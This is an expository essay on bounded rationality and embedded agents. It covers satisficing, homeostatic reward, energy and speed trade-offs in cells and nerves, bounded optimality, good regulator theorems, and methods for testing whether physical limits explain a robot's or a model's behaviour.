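The exponents $n$ and $m$ set how strongly large deficits outweigh small ones. If both are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. An agent that is 30 units short of energy and 40 short of water then has a drive of 50. Ten units of food reduce it to 44.7, a reward of 5.3, while ten units of water reduce it to 42.4, a reward of 7.6, so drinking is the better choice. If the agent had all the energy it needed but was still 40 units short of water, the same food would push its energy past the set point and raise the drive from 40 to 41.2, a reward of −1.2.

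Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which seeks these rewards is also keeping its body stable. The reason becomes clear when we add up the rewards, giving a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below one:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D(h_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D(h_{t+1}).$$

The agent can't change its present drive, $D(h_0)$, so it can get more reward only by reducing its future drives. Discounting is essential because with $\gamma = 1$ and a fixed end, the sum of rewards would depend only on the first and last states. An agent could then go hungry all week without losing any reward, as long as it ate just before the week ended.

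*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine, a brain chemical that carries information about reward. The dopamine response to the taste of salt depends on whether the animal is short of sodium, as we should expect if the reward for salt depends on the deficit. The theory explained less about how a brain adjusts values it has already learned. An animal that learned the way to food while hungry should value the trip less after a meal, and *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to cover this.

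The drive is a flawed guide to survival because it measures distance from the set points instead of distance from death. Suppose an agent dies when either deficit reaches 75. With both exponents at 2, an agent with deficits of 50 and 50 has a higher drive than one with deficits of 0 and 70, although the second is much closer to dying. Raising $n$ to 4 reverses the order, so a designer has to choose the exponents with the fatal limits in mind. The exponents also determine how much water a meal is worth, which reintroduces a comparison that Simon had left out.

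### Is satisficing a kind of optimising?

Simon objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who has stable preferences and is skilled at computation. He proposed *satisficing* as an alternative, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Critics replied that economists already had a theory of this behaviour.

Their reply has a good mathematical basis. Suppose options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and looking at each one costs $c$. If the agent already has an option worth $r$, another look improves on it by $(1-r)^2/2$ on average. The agent should go on looking as long as this gain is larger than $c$, so it should accept any option worth at least

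$$r^* = 1 - \sqrt{2c}.$$

If each look reduces the payoff by 0.02, the acceptance level is 0.8. The agent looks at five options on average and accepts one worth about 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after subtracting 0.1 for the looks. No other rule does better, so in this case an optimiser and a satisficer with the right level behave identically.

Callebaut argues that Simon's theory is about how an agent decides, and that in most natural situations no machine or brain could compute the optimum. He rejects the critics' argument that Simon's whole programme is "just a minor tweak" to the theory of optimal search. The critics reduce bounded rationality to satisficing, and satisficing to search that takes into account the resources used in computing. Callebaut quotes their argument in a version by Jonathan Bendor, who also disagrees with it. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information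 processing costs* (2012) describes it as still an open question whether satisficers act optimally within their resources or optimisation is the wrong concept altogether. Its model takes the first view and treats satisficing as the choice rule of an agent with limited resources.

The formula for $r^*$ is hard to apply because the agent needs to know how much of its resources a look uses and how the values are spread, and it can learn the spread only by looking. Working backwards through all possible states, as Houston and McNamara do, soon takes much more computation. With two needs, 100 levels of each and 100 periods, the table has a million entries, and with six needs it has $10^{14}$.

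We could also include the resources this calculation uses in the problem. Suppose an agent uses a level of 0.6 out of habit. It ends up with 0.75 on average, only 0.05 less than with the best rule. Finding the right level should therefore use up no more than 0.05, as much as two and a half looks. But to know this, the agent must already know how much it would gain from the calculation. Working that out takes another calculation, which uses resources too, and so on without end. At some point the agent has to follow a rule that it has not shown to be the best.

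Simon's rule for adjusting the level avoids the regress because the agent simply raises its level after successes and lowers it after failures, without having to know any costs or distributions. A crude rule like this can be good enough. In the example, levels of 0.6 and 0.9 both give 0.75, so an agent can miss the best level by a good deal and lose only about 6 per cent. The rule is much less suitable where a small error is fatal, as with the battery level at which a robot turns back to its charger.

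Much of the dispute goes away once we ask who does the calculating. In *Made to Measure*, Bullock and Todd accept that scientists can calculate an optimum as a benchmark for an animal's behaviour, as long as they don't conclude that the animal calculates it too. Similarly, a manufacturer can run a long calculation once and install the resulting rule in a million vacuum cleaners. The question is then which program does best on a given machine, and such a program is called boundedly optimal. The regress stops outside the agent, but the rule is reliable only in environments like those it was worked out for.

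Bullock and Todd add that the value of a benchmark depends on how it weights different situations. In their example, students may sensibly prefer a professor whose advice on job offers is right 70 per cent of the time to one who is right 80 per cent of the time, if the second professor's mistakes are about the most common or important choices. Similarly, a cleaning robot that misjudges one staircase in a hundred is worse than one that misjudges one rug in ten, because a mistake on the stairs can cause a fall.

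I expect the two accounts to differ most when costs change. If the cost of a look suddenly rises from 0.02 to 0.08 and the agent knows it, an optimiser should immediately lower its level from 0.8 to 0.6, according to the formula. A satisficer that learns only from success and failure should stay at 0.8 until disappointing results lead it to lower its level.

There is some evidence that people learn in the second way. Lejarraga and Hertwig analysed existing data in which 198 people made 100 choices between a safe payment and a risky one in each of twelve problems. They compared six models of how people chose, and the best by far was one in which people stay with an option if the latest result was at least as good as the one before, and otherwise tend to switch. They point out that this is a kind of satisficing in which each result sets the level the next one must reach. People also switched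 between options more when the problem involved losses than when it involved gains, as Simon's organism would if a loss counts as being short of food. Lejarraga and Hertwig rightly call this link speculative, because nobody in the experiment was at risk of starving.

### Energy, speed and accuracy in a bacterium

The examples so far have used invented numbers. Researchers have worked out the trade-offs between limits in a few organisms, and *E. coli* is the best-known example. When the concentration of a chemical changes, the cell's signalling activity jumps and then returns to its usual level, which lets the cell respond to the next change. Biologists call this sensory adaptation. If the activity doesn't return exactly to its usual level, the remaining difference is the error $\varepsilon$.

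Lan and colleagues (2012) showed that a cell can adapt accurately only by continually spending energy, as Wang, Lan and Tang (2015) recount in *Energy dissipation in an adaptive molecular circuit*. They also derived a relation between the power the cell spends, the speed $\omega$ at which it adapts and the error that remains. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017) explains that the derivation assumes fast signalling and much slower chemical control. In simplified form, the relation is

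$$\text{power} \propto \omega \ln\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant that depends on the circuit. Adapting twice as fast takes twice the power. Accuracy is cheaper, because of the logarithm: cutting the error from a tenth of $\varepsilon_0$ to a hundredth also takes only twice the power.

The relation suggests that a starving cell should give up speed before accuracy. If a cell's error is $0.01\varepsilon_0$ and its power falls by half, it can adapt at half the speed with the same accuracy, or at the same speed with ten times the error. Lan and colleagues left cells in a medium without nutrients and tracked their signalling with fluorescent proteins. As the cells lost energy, they adapted more slowly but just as accurately.

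*Non-equilibrium dynamics of adaptation in sensory systems* (2020) reports that Lan and colleagues found the cell's trade-off between the three to be nearly optimal. This is compatible with Mattingly and colleagues' finding that the cell misses most of the information outside it, because a cell can use energy efficiently to run a circuit that is still noisy. According to the 2020 paper, dissipation calculated from what researchers can measure is only a minimum for the energy a system uses. In nerve cells, electrical activity uses far more than that minimum.

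Both energy and the range of chemical tagging on its receptors limit the cell's accuracy. The cell uses these tags, called methyl groups, to record the background concentration. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the error can fall exponentially as the range of tagging increases. A cell with too small a range would therefore gain little accuracy from extra energy, just as Simon's organism gained little from a bigger store when it could see only two moves ahead.

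### Speed and accuracy in nerves

Because space is limited, a nerve can contain either a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which are slower but together carry more information. If a fibre's speed and firing rate are both proportional to its diameter, halving the diameter doubles the delay. It also halves each fibre's information rate, but four times as many fibres fit into the same space, so the total information rate doubles. For a nerve of a given size, the total rate $R$ is then proportional to the delay $T$.

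*Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2019), by Nakahira and colleagues, works out what this does to control. Imagine a rider whose bicycle a bumpy trail can push sideways by up to one unit in each time step. During a delay of $T$ steps, the bumps can push the bicycle $T$ units off course before any correction takes effect. The rider's corrections are also imprecise. The uncertainty grows by one unit per step, and $R$ bits of information divide it by $2^R$, so it settles at $1/(2^R-1)$. The largest error is

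$$T + \frac{1}{2^R - 1}.$$

With $R = 0.1\,T$, a nerve with a delay of one step gives an error of 14.9 units, because its information is coarse. A delay of ten steps gives an error of 11 units, nearly all of it from the delay. The best delay is about four steps, which gives an error of 7.1 units. Minimising either delay or imprecision alone therefore produces a worse nerve than accepting a moderate amount of both.

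Nakahira and colleagues tested the idea with a driving game in which people steered along a winding trail while bumps disturbed the wheel. The experimenters delayed the steering, made it coarser, or did both. When they linked the two so that finer steering came with more delay, people made the smallest errors at intermediate settings. The total error was roughly the sum of the errors from the bumps and the bends, as it would be if separate control loops handled them. The result supports the account of how delay and imprecision combine, but because the experimenters altered the steering and not people's nerves, it doesn't show that nerve fibres evolved their thickness for this reason.

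The best compromise between speed and precision differs for bumps and bends. A bump comes without warning, so its correction has to be fast even if it is crude. The rider can see a bend in advance, so a slow, precise signal about it will still arrive in time. A body with both thick and thin fibres can therefore steer more quickly and accurately than one whose fibres are all the same thickness. Nakahira and colleagues call this a "diversity-enabled sweet spot", and it gives a physical reason for pairing a fast reflex with a slow planner, as robot designers also do.

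In *Fitts' Law for speed-accuracy trade-off describes a diversity-enabled sweet spot* (2019), the same researchers apply the idea to reaching for a target. Under Fitts's law, the time to reach a target grows with the logarithm of the ratio of its distance to its width. Each halving of the width therefore adds about the same amount of time, so a person can hit a much smaller target by moving only a little more slowly. The researchers attribute this to the body's mix of fast, imprecise components and slow, precise ones. A robot arm with only one kind of motor may have to slow down more than a person does for the same gain in precision.

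## Fitting the agent's reasoning inside the world it reasons about

An analyst working out the best rule for a foraging animal can write down the animal's whole world and study it from outside. An embedded agent doing the same for itself has to use a memory and a processor that are parts of that world. Demski and Garrabrant argue that it cannot hold a complete model there. Such a model would include every detail of the agent, so the agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else. If a robot's computer simulated the house around it exactly, it would also have to simulate itself simulating the house, and so on without end. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) uses this recursion to argue that no computer can exactly simulate the universe that contains it.

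The argument is incomplete if "big" refers to the length of a description. A *quine* is a program that prints its own complete text by filling in a stored template with a copy of the template itself. A whole world can have a short description too. The rules of the Game of Life fit into a few sentences, and together with a starting pattern they determine everything that happens on the grid, including what an agent made of cells does. With infinite memory, even a full copy would fit, because the even-numbered memory cells could hold a copy of the whole memory and leave the odd-numbered ones free for the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant themselves allow that an agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

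For finite memory, the reply is to count states instead of descriptions. An agent with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ internal states. If the rest of the world can be in at least two states for each of these, the whole has at least $2^{n+1}$ states. At least two of them must leave the agent in the same internal state, so it cannot tell them apart. *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism* applies similar reasoning to an observer who is part of the system he measures. The count assumes that the world can vary independently of the agent. If ten bits of memory always matched ten squares of floor, and nothing else existed, the agent's state would determine the state of the whole world. In a real house the assumption holds, because dust can move while the robot is in another room.

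A quine does not avoid this limit, because it contains its own text but not a record of its changing state as it runs. A short description of its world saves an agent memory, but the agent has to run the description to learn anything from it, which takes computing time on a processor inside that world.

### Predictions that change what they predict

An agent's model can affect the world it describes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. No map of that road can be accurate, however much paper the mapmaker has. Players of rock-paper-scissors would face a similar problem if each could predict the other. Game theory avoids the contradiction by having each player choose each move with a probability of one third. A construction called a reflective oracle extends this use of randomness to agents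 that learn about one another, but those agents need unlimited processing power.

Self-knowledge causes problems for an agent even without an opponent. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and wants as much money as possible. If it knows that it will take the ten, the probability that it takes the five is zero. When it tries to calculate what would happen if it took the five, it has to divide zero by zero.

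An agent that reasons by proof can choose a five-dollar bill over a ten-dollar bill. Suppose it takes the five if it can prove that doing so leads to more money, and otherwise takes the ten. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of $P$, it would take the five. Both halves of $P$ would then be true, the second because in logic a false condition implies anything. A proof of $P$ would therefore make $P$ true. By Löb's theorem, whenever we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, we can prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof of $P$ and takes the five.

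Ordinary planning programs avoid this by treating their next action as a free input, as Alexei does with his controller. This simplification is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, because the furniture does not respond to its plans. It is less safe when other agents can predict the robot or run the same program.

### Learning without a true hypothesis

Bayesian learning starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that predicted the observations well. Many of its guarantees assume *realizability*, meaning that the true world is on the list. An agent much smaller than its world usually fails this condition, because it can't store even one hypothesis that is right in every detail.

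Suppose dirt falls equally often in the left and right halves of a room, but a cleaning robot considers only two hypotheses, that 60 per cent falls on the left or that 60 per cent falls on the right. Each patch on the left multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each patch on the right divides them by 1.5. After 144 patches, a surplus of 12 on one side is quite ordinary, and it gives odds of about 130 to 1, which makes the robot more than 99 per cent sure of a false hypothesis. The surplus wanders at random and keeps returning to zero, so the robot will later become just as sure of the other hypothesis and will keep switching between the two for ever.

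Demski and Garrabrant list this endless oscillation among several possible failures. The agent's probabilities may also not match the actual frequencies, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify causes. The agent still has one guarantee. Its total prediction error, measured in bits, can exceed that of any hypothesis on its list by at most $\log_2(1/\text{prior})$. The robot gave each hypothesis a prior of one half, so its total error is never more than one bit above that of the better hypothesis. But both hypotheses predict poorly. Each does about 0.03 bits per patch worse than the truth on average, or 29 bits over 1,000 patches. AIXI's predictions have a similar guarantee relative to every predictor that a computer can run, but existing proofs that it *acts* well assume realizability.

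If the true physics has a short description, the agent's list of hypotheses would include it, but the agent could not use it in the normal way. To test a hypothesis, the agent has to know what it predicts, and the agent may not have time to work that out. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*. The agent could give provisional probabilities to unproved consequences and update them as it proves more, but no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, and the agent's beliefs can again swing wildly. "Logical induction", which Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016, sets a more modest standard by requiring only that nobody can reliably win money from the agent with bets based on facts that are quick to compute.

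### The best program for a given machine

If an agent can neither model its world completely nor work out all the consequences of its beliefs, we need some other standard for good reasoning. The one that Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose applies to the agent's program. Let $M$ be a machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ the average score of program $l$ on that machine, over a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with known probabilities. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program for the machine scores higher:

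$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

The definition of bounded optimality depends on the difference between computable and feasible behaviour. Behaviour is computable if some program eventually produces the right action, and feasible if some program on the agent's machine produces it on time. A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose the right move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long and lose on the clock. Perfect play is therefore computable but not feasible. If the machine can run only a finite set of programs, a bounded-optimal program always exists, because one of them must score at least as well as the rest.

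Russell and Subramanian use a mail-sorting machine as their example. Suppose it has two programs for reading addresses: a fast one that takes 0.2 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time, and an accurate one that takes 0.5 seconds and is right 98 per cent of the time. The machine can run either program, or run the fast one and then the accurate one, and use the best answer it has when the next letter arrives. If it has no answer by then, the letter jams and scores zero.

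| When the next letter arrives | Fast | Accurate | Fast, then accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After exactly 0.4 seconds | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| After exactly 0.6 seconds | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| At any time within one second, all equally likely | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

If letters arrive every 0.4 seconds, the accurate program sorts none of them, because it needs 0.5 seconds for each. On a machine twice as fast, it would need 0.25 seconds and would do better than the fast program. When the arrival time is uncertain, running both programs beats running either alone, because the fast program's answer is ready if the next letter arrives before the accurate program finishes. If there is a fixed penalty for each second of delay instead of a deadline, the accurate program does better only if that penalty is less than about 0.27 of the value of a correctly sorted letter.

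Choosing the program in advance avoids the regress of calculations about calculations, but it moves the problem of realizability from the agent to the designer, who now has to know the environments and their probabilities. The search is also enormous. Russell and Subramanian imagine a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits, which allows about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ programs. At least one of them must play best under tournament conditions, but nobody knows which. They construct programs only for much simpler machines, such as the mail sorter.

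### When the world runs the program

In this definition, the environment responds to the agent's actions but never touches its program. Orseau and Ring remove that protection in stages:

1. They begin with programs that have limited time and memory. At each step, a program chooses an action and also the program that will run at the next step, so it can rewrite itself.
2. They move the program and its memory into the environment. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the environment returns the one that actually runs, which may be different. Actions and observations no longer need channels of their own, because the environment can read and write directly in the agent's memory.
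3. They let the environment do the computing, which removes the time limit.
4. They limit the first program to $\tilde{l}$ bits. Without this limit, the best starting program might be infinitely long. After the first step it can grow or shrink as the environment allows.

If $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time $t$, the value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

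Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next content, $u$ is the score for the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on time $t$. The best agent is the highest-value starting program of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits.

An example shows what this adds to bounded optimality. Program A does one unit of work per step, but at each step its surroundings have a 10 per cent chance of permanently corrupting it. Program B uses a fifth of its time to check and repair its own memory, so it does only 0.8 units per step but cuts the chance of corruption to 2 per cent. A would be better if nothing could alter either program, but with these risks A does an average of 10 units of work before it fails, while B does 40.

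No computer can carry out the general calculation. Since nobody knows the true environment, Orseau and Ring let $\rho$ be a weighted mixture of all the environments that a program could generate, and no program can compute that mixture exactly. The best program is still a finite string of bits that the environment can run, even though the procedure for finding it is uncomputable. A designer could replace $\rho$ with one particular model of the world, but the answer would be only as good as the model, and with a limit of 1,000 bits there would still be more than $10^{301}$ programs to compare.

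Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring's framework defines an agent's intelligence through a kind of super-intelligent designer, who studies reality from outside and then places an agent in it. An agent inside the world can't do that, so the definition doesn't show how it should reason. Orseau and Ring accept something close to this. Their framework deliberately avoids the problem of self-reference by scoring each program on its results, so the best program reasons about itself only as far as doing so improves those results. The objection seems right if we want a theory of reasoning, but it matters less if we want a standard for comparing finished designs.

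### A world bigger than any agent

According to the *big world hypothesis*, an agent is so much smaller than its world that it does better to keep adapting than to settle on one fixed solution. Suppose a cleaning robot has enough memory for the dirt pattern of one room but works in a house with ten rooms. It will probably do better if it relearns the pattern of each room it enters than if it stores an average of all ten.

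Earlier work built this idea into experiments by limiting the agent's memory or computation directly. Lewandowski and colleagues' agent is always a finite region of a larger world, so they don't need to impose a limit. They prove that the agent's finite internal state limits its capacity, so there is always some behaviour it can't produce.

They also propose a measure of continual adaptation, which they call *interactivity*. It uses algorithmic complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence:

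$$\text{interactivity} = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}).$$

The future here means the agent's next $T$ inputs and outputs. A robot that always turns left scores low because a very short program describes its future. A robot that turns at random also scores low, because its future is complex but its past doesn't help predict it. An agent scores high only if its behaviour is complex but follows from its experience.

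As a measure of learning, this formula has a gap. A robot that endlessly replays a stored random route of 1,000 moves scores high over its next 1,000 moves, since the route is complex and its past contains a copy, yet the robot learns nothing. The version in the experiments does better here. No agent can compute $K$ in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. They compare a predictor that keeps learning with a copy that stops:

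$$\text{interactivity} \approx \sum \left(\text{error}^2_{\text{frozen}} - \text{error}^2_{\text{learning}}\right).$$

If the frozen copy's squared errors add up to 50 and the learner's to 20, the agent scores 30. On a route the predictor already knows perfectly, neither makes errors, so the score is zero. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent seeking this kind of interactivity is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning it does worse than it could. The second result follows almost directly from the measure, since an agent that stops learning is the same as its frozen copy. The proof therefore shows how to construct a task that requires endless learning, which is useful for testing algorithms, but it doesn't show that cleaning a house is such a task.

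In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, so it had to produce behaviour that it could learn to predict but couldn't predict yet. A linear function made the predictions and a deep neural network chose the actions. When the network used ReLU units, a common type that sets negative signals to zero, its interactivity collapsed and its actions had no predictable structure. A deep network with only linear layers sustained its interactivity. It produced a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear function could predict only for a short time. Adding layers to the linear network greatly increased its interactivity, while making the layers wider helped only slightly.

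This is a striking weakness in the more common kind of network, though a linear predictor may have favoured linear behaviour, and there was no outside world to adapt to. Interactivity also differs from adaptation in Ashby's sense, because a robot could score well on interactivity by inventing ever more elaborate paths while its battery ran down.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

An agent may have to model some things even though it can't model everything. Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof that it must in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They hoped the result would lead engineers to start by building a model and give brain scientists a theoretical reason to look for one.

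In their theorem, the state of the system $S$ and the response of the regulator $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of $Z$. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator gives one fixed response to each state of the system, so $R = h(S)$ for some function $h$.

The robot at the heater knob shows how the proof works. After an odd knock it can't return the knob to 0, but it can always return it to 1. Suppose that after a knock of three it sometimes turns the knob back by two, which leaves it at 1, and sometimes leaves it alone, at 3. It could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing whichever of the two is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes from the same state. It may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as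 unnecessary complexity. They acknowledge that regulators with such complexity can be optimal without being models, so by their own account "every" in the title is too strong.

The larger problem with these theorems is that their definition of a model is too loose. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green so steeply sloped that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's position, because a constant is a function of anything. The putter therefore meets the definition, but it clearly isn't a model of the hole. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* concludes that a fixed response to each state is at best a necessary condition for having a model. The good regulator theorem's proof also assumes that the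 regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which no embedded agent can count on.

Control theorists later proved a stricter version, the *internal model principle*, in which the controller's states must mirror those of whatever disturbs the system. Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets this condition as well, because its length follows the height of the ground. He would count something as a model only if it makes predictions the agent can use, and a spring makes none.

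Several people have tried to repair the theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post from January 2025, covers a regulator that observes only part of the situation. It proves that the simplest optimal regulator responds differently to two readings only if they imply different probabilities for the state of the system. The regulator therefore behaves as if it calculated those probabilities. The post stresses that this result concerns only inputs and outputs, and a lookup table would satisfy it equally well.

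*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives conditions under which an agent must store a model. The agent must make the best possible decisions, receive its information in at least two instalments, and keep as little as possible of the first. The second instalment must be able to determine which of many different tasks the agent faces. Suppose a robot gathers clues in the morning about which of four rooms the dog is in. If its afternoon job is always to clean the kitchen when the dog is probably elsewhere, it needs to keep only one bit. If the job could involve any of the rooms, with any penalty for disturbing the dog, it has to remember the probability that the dog is in each one. In general, what the agent stores must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states, given the first instalment. The need to save memory is part of what forces the agent to store a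 model and discard everything else, so this version of the theorem suits small agents. But the conditions are demanding, and a thermostat with a single job doesn't meet them.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a different route and cover every good regulator, including one that regulates its own body. They start from a set of good joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set $R$ lies entirely within the good states and the system never leaves $R$ once it is inside. For each internal state $x$, an observer can then treat the agent as believing that the environment is in one of the states

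$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in R \,\}.$$

These beliefs provably change consistently. After each action and reading, the new belief includes every state of the environment that the old belief, the action and the reading leave possible.

For example, a robot that uses 100 joules a metre could drive out until half its charge is gone and then retrace its path. If it has 10,000 joules left on the way back, an observer can treat it as believing that its charger is within 100 metres. The belief is correct and changes as the robot drives, even though the robot has no map and never measures distance.

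The theorem covers every good regulator because it allows the model to be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has beliefs that change with the evidence. Most robots and animals fall between the two. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent, and that another observer could choose a different goal or set $R$. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Their proof is for worlds without randomness, and they don't expect it to be obvious how to extend it to random ones.

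### Which physical limits the theory covers

These theories treat the four limits very unevenly.

| Theory | Energy | Sensing | Action | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Subramanian | Absent | Partial view of the world | A given list of actions | Computing time, in full |
| Orseau and Ring | Hidden in $\rho$ | Hidden in $\rho$ | Hidden in $\rho$ | Computing time, set by the environment |
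| Lewandowski and colleagues | Absent | A finite set of input cells | A finite set of output cells | Steps of the world |
| Conant and Ashby | Absent | Perfect | A given table of outcomes | Absent |
| Virgo and colleagues | Absent | Partial view of the world | A given list of actions | Steps, with no time for computing |

The theories cover timing more fully than the other limits, but only the time that computing takes. None of them gives a braking distance or a maximum force, though an analyst can write both into the rules of the environment.

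Energy is harder to add to these definitions. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the next state of the world depends only on its present state and the agent's action. Two programs that choose the same actions at the same times therefore have the same effects, even if one drains the battery much faster. In Orseau and Ring's definition, computing can use energy because the world does the computing, but someone has to specify in $\rho$ how much it uses.

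The omission can change which program is best. In the energy budget for the 100 watt-hour robot, another 10 watts of computing was worthwhile only if it made each working hour at least 19 per cent more productive. A program that is right 98 per cent of the time gets only about 9 per cent more done per working hour than one that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the more accurate program needed those 10 watts, the robot would get less done overall, even with no deadline.

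## Testing whether the limits explain the behaviour

Suppose a robot cleans its way along a corridor, away from its charger, and turns back after 290 metres. It started with a full charge of 145,000 joules. Cleaning uses 400 joules a metre and driving home uses 100, so it has 29,000 joules left, exactly enough to get back. The energy limit seems to explain the turn, but a designer may instead have programmed the robot to turn at 20 per cent charge, which is also 29,000 joules. Or the robot may have learned in training to turn at a particular door, and would do so with any battery.

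To tell these explanations apart, the analyst works out what each predicts would happen if one limit changed, then changes only that limit.

| Change | Turns when it must, to get home | Turns at 20 per cent | Turns at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 m | 290 m | 290 m |
| Battery of twice the capacity | 580 m | 580 m | 290 m |
| Second charger, 290 m along | 348 m | 290 m | 290 m |

Doubling the battery can rule out only the habit, because the designer's rule and the energy calculation always lead to the same behaviour in this corridor. The second charger can distinguish the rule from the calculation, provided the robot knows where that charger is.

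Changing one limit and nothing else takes care. A bigger battery is heavier, so the robot should carry a dummy of the same weight in the comparison runs. The analyst should also note when the behaviour changes. If the robot goes on to 348 metres as soon as it learns of the second charger, it is responding to the limit itself. If it does so only after engineers retrain it, the limit explains why training produced that rule, but the robot isn't tracking its energy. Nobody tested Grey Walter's tortoises this way, so their hunger remains unconfirmed.

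*Choosing What to Observe* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to models that read documents. The model sees a blurred form and can enlarge only a few regions of it. One region, the route field, shows which of two price tables holds the answer. If the model has two reads left, it should read the route field and then the right table. If it has only one, it should read one of the tables. This gives it a 75 per cent chance of being right, because half the time it picks the table with the answer, and otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. If it read the route field instead, it would have to guess the answer and would have a 50 per cent chance.

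A model that plans and a model that always starts with the route field both read that field first when two reads are left, but the planning model makes a different choice when only one is left. Five open-weight models each faced 40 pairs of these cases, and none ever made the correct switch, perhaps partly because they had to answer without reasoning first. GPT-5 mini switched correctly in all 48 of its pairs.

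GPT-5 mini did worse when the route field could be wrong. The researchers held the field's reliability at 74 per cent and changed other features of the task, so that reading the field first was only sometimes the best choice. At low reasoning effort, the model read it first nearly every time. In the first test it had taken account of how many reads it had left, but here it did not take account of how useful a read was.

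### Costs fitted afterwards

It is too easy to explain behaviour by appealing to a cost nobody has measured. Any behaviour is optimal under some invented cost, because we can assign zero cost to the observed action and give every other action a cost greater than anything it could gain.

Less blatant versions are harder to spot. The agent in the section on timing, whose answers improved as $1 - e^{-t/2}$, did best to think for $t^* = 2\ln(1/2c)$ seconds when waiting cost $c$ per second. Turned round, the formula reads

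$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t^*/2}.$$

An agent that thinks for 6 seconds is optimal if the penalty for waiting is 0.025 per second. Any other thinking time would be optimal under a different penalty, so how long an agent thinks isn't evidence for or against the theory.

The best remedy is to measure the penalty before predicting the behaviour. Wawerla and Vaughan fixed their robot's currents and discount rate before they predicted how long it should charge, so their simulation could have contradicted the prediction. Where nobody can measure a penalty directly, an experimenter may still be able to multiply it. If the penalty for waiting doubles, then by the formula the agent should think for $2\ln 2$, or about 1.4, seconds less, whatever the original penalty was, as long as it was thinking for longer than that. An agent that cuts its thinking by only 0.3 seconds does not fit the formula. A defender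 of the explanation could still fit that result by choosing a different curve for how answers improve with time, so the analyst needs to measure that curve beforehand too.

### Evolved agents

In a simulation, the experimenter sets the limits and can rerun evolution under different ones. In 1993, Peter Todd and Stewart Wilson proposed using this method to find out which abilities an environment favours. Their simulated creatures lived on a grid with food, and their sensors, internal states and actions could all evolve. Creatures with no sensors or no memory could therefore evolve if the layout of the food favoured them.

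Whether a sensor is worth its energy depends on how food is laid out. Suppose a creature moves forward one row at a time and can step into any of three squares. If 10 per cent of squares have food, at random, a blind creature eats on 10 per cent of its steps. One that can see the three squares eats on 27 per cent, so its sensor is worth having if it uses less energy per step than 0.17 meals provide. If the food lies in a straight line, a blind creature that walks along it eats at every step and would gain nothing from a sensor. If the food alternates between left and right, a blind creature with one bit of memory can eat as often as one with a sensor.

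McHale and Husbands, in *Incorporating Energy Expenditure into Evolutionary Robotics Fitness Measures*, varied the cost of energy instead of the layout. They evolved neural networks to control a simulated robot that had to catch one of 24 balls in its jaws. Some robots scored only for closeness to a ball. For the others, the experimenters multiplied this score by

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(E-600)/150}},$$

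where $E$ is the energy the robot used. A robot that used 300 units kept 88 per cent of its score, and one that used 900 kept 12 per cent.

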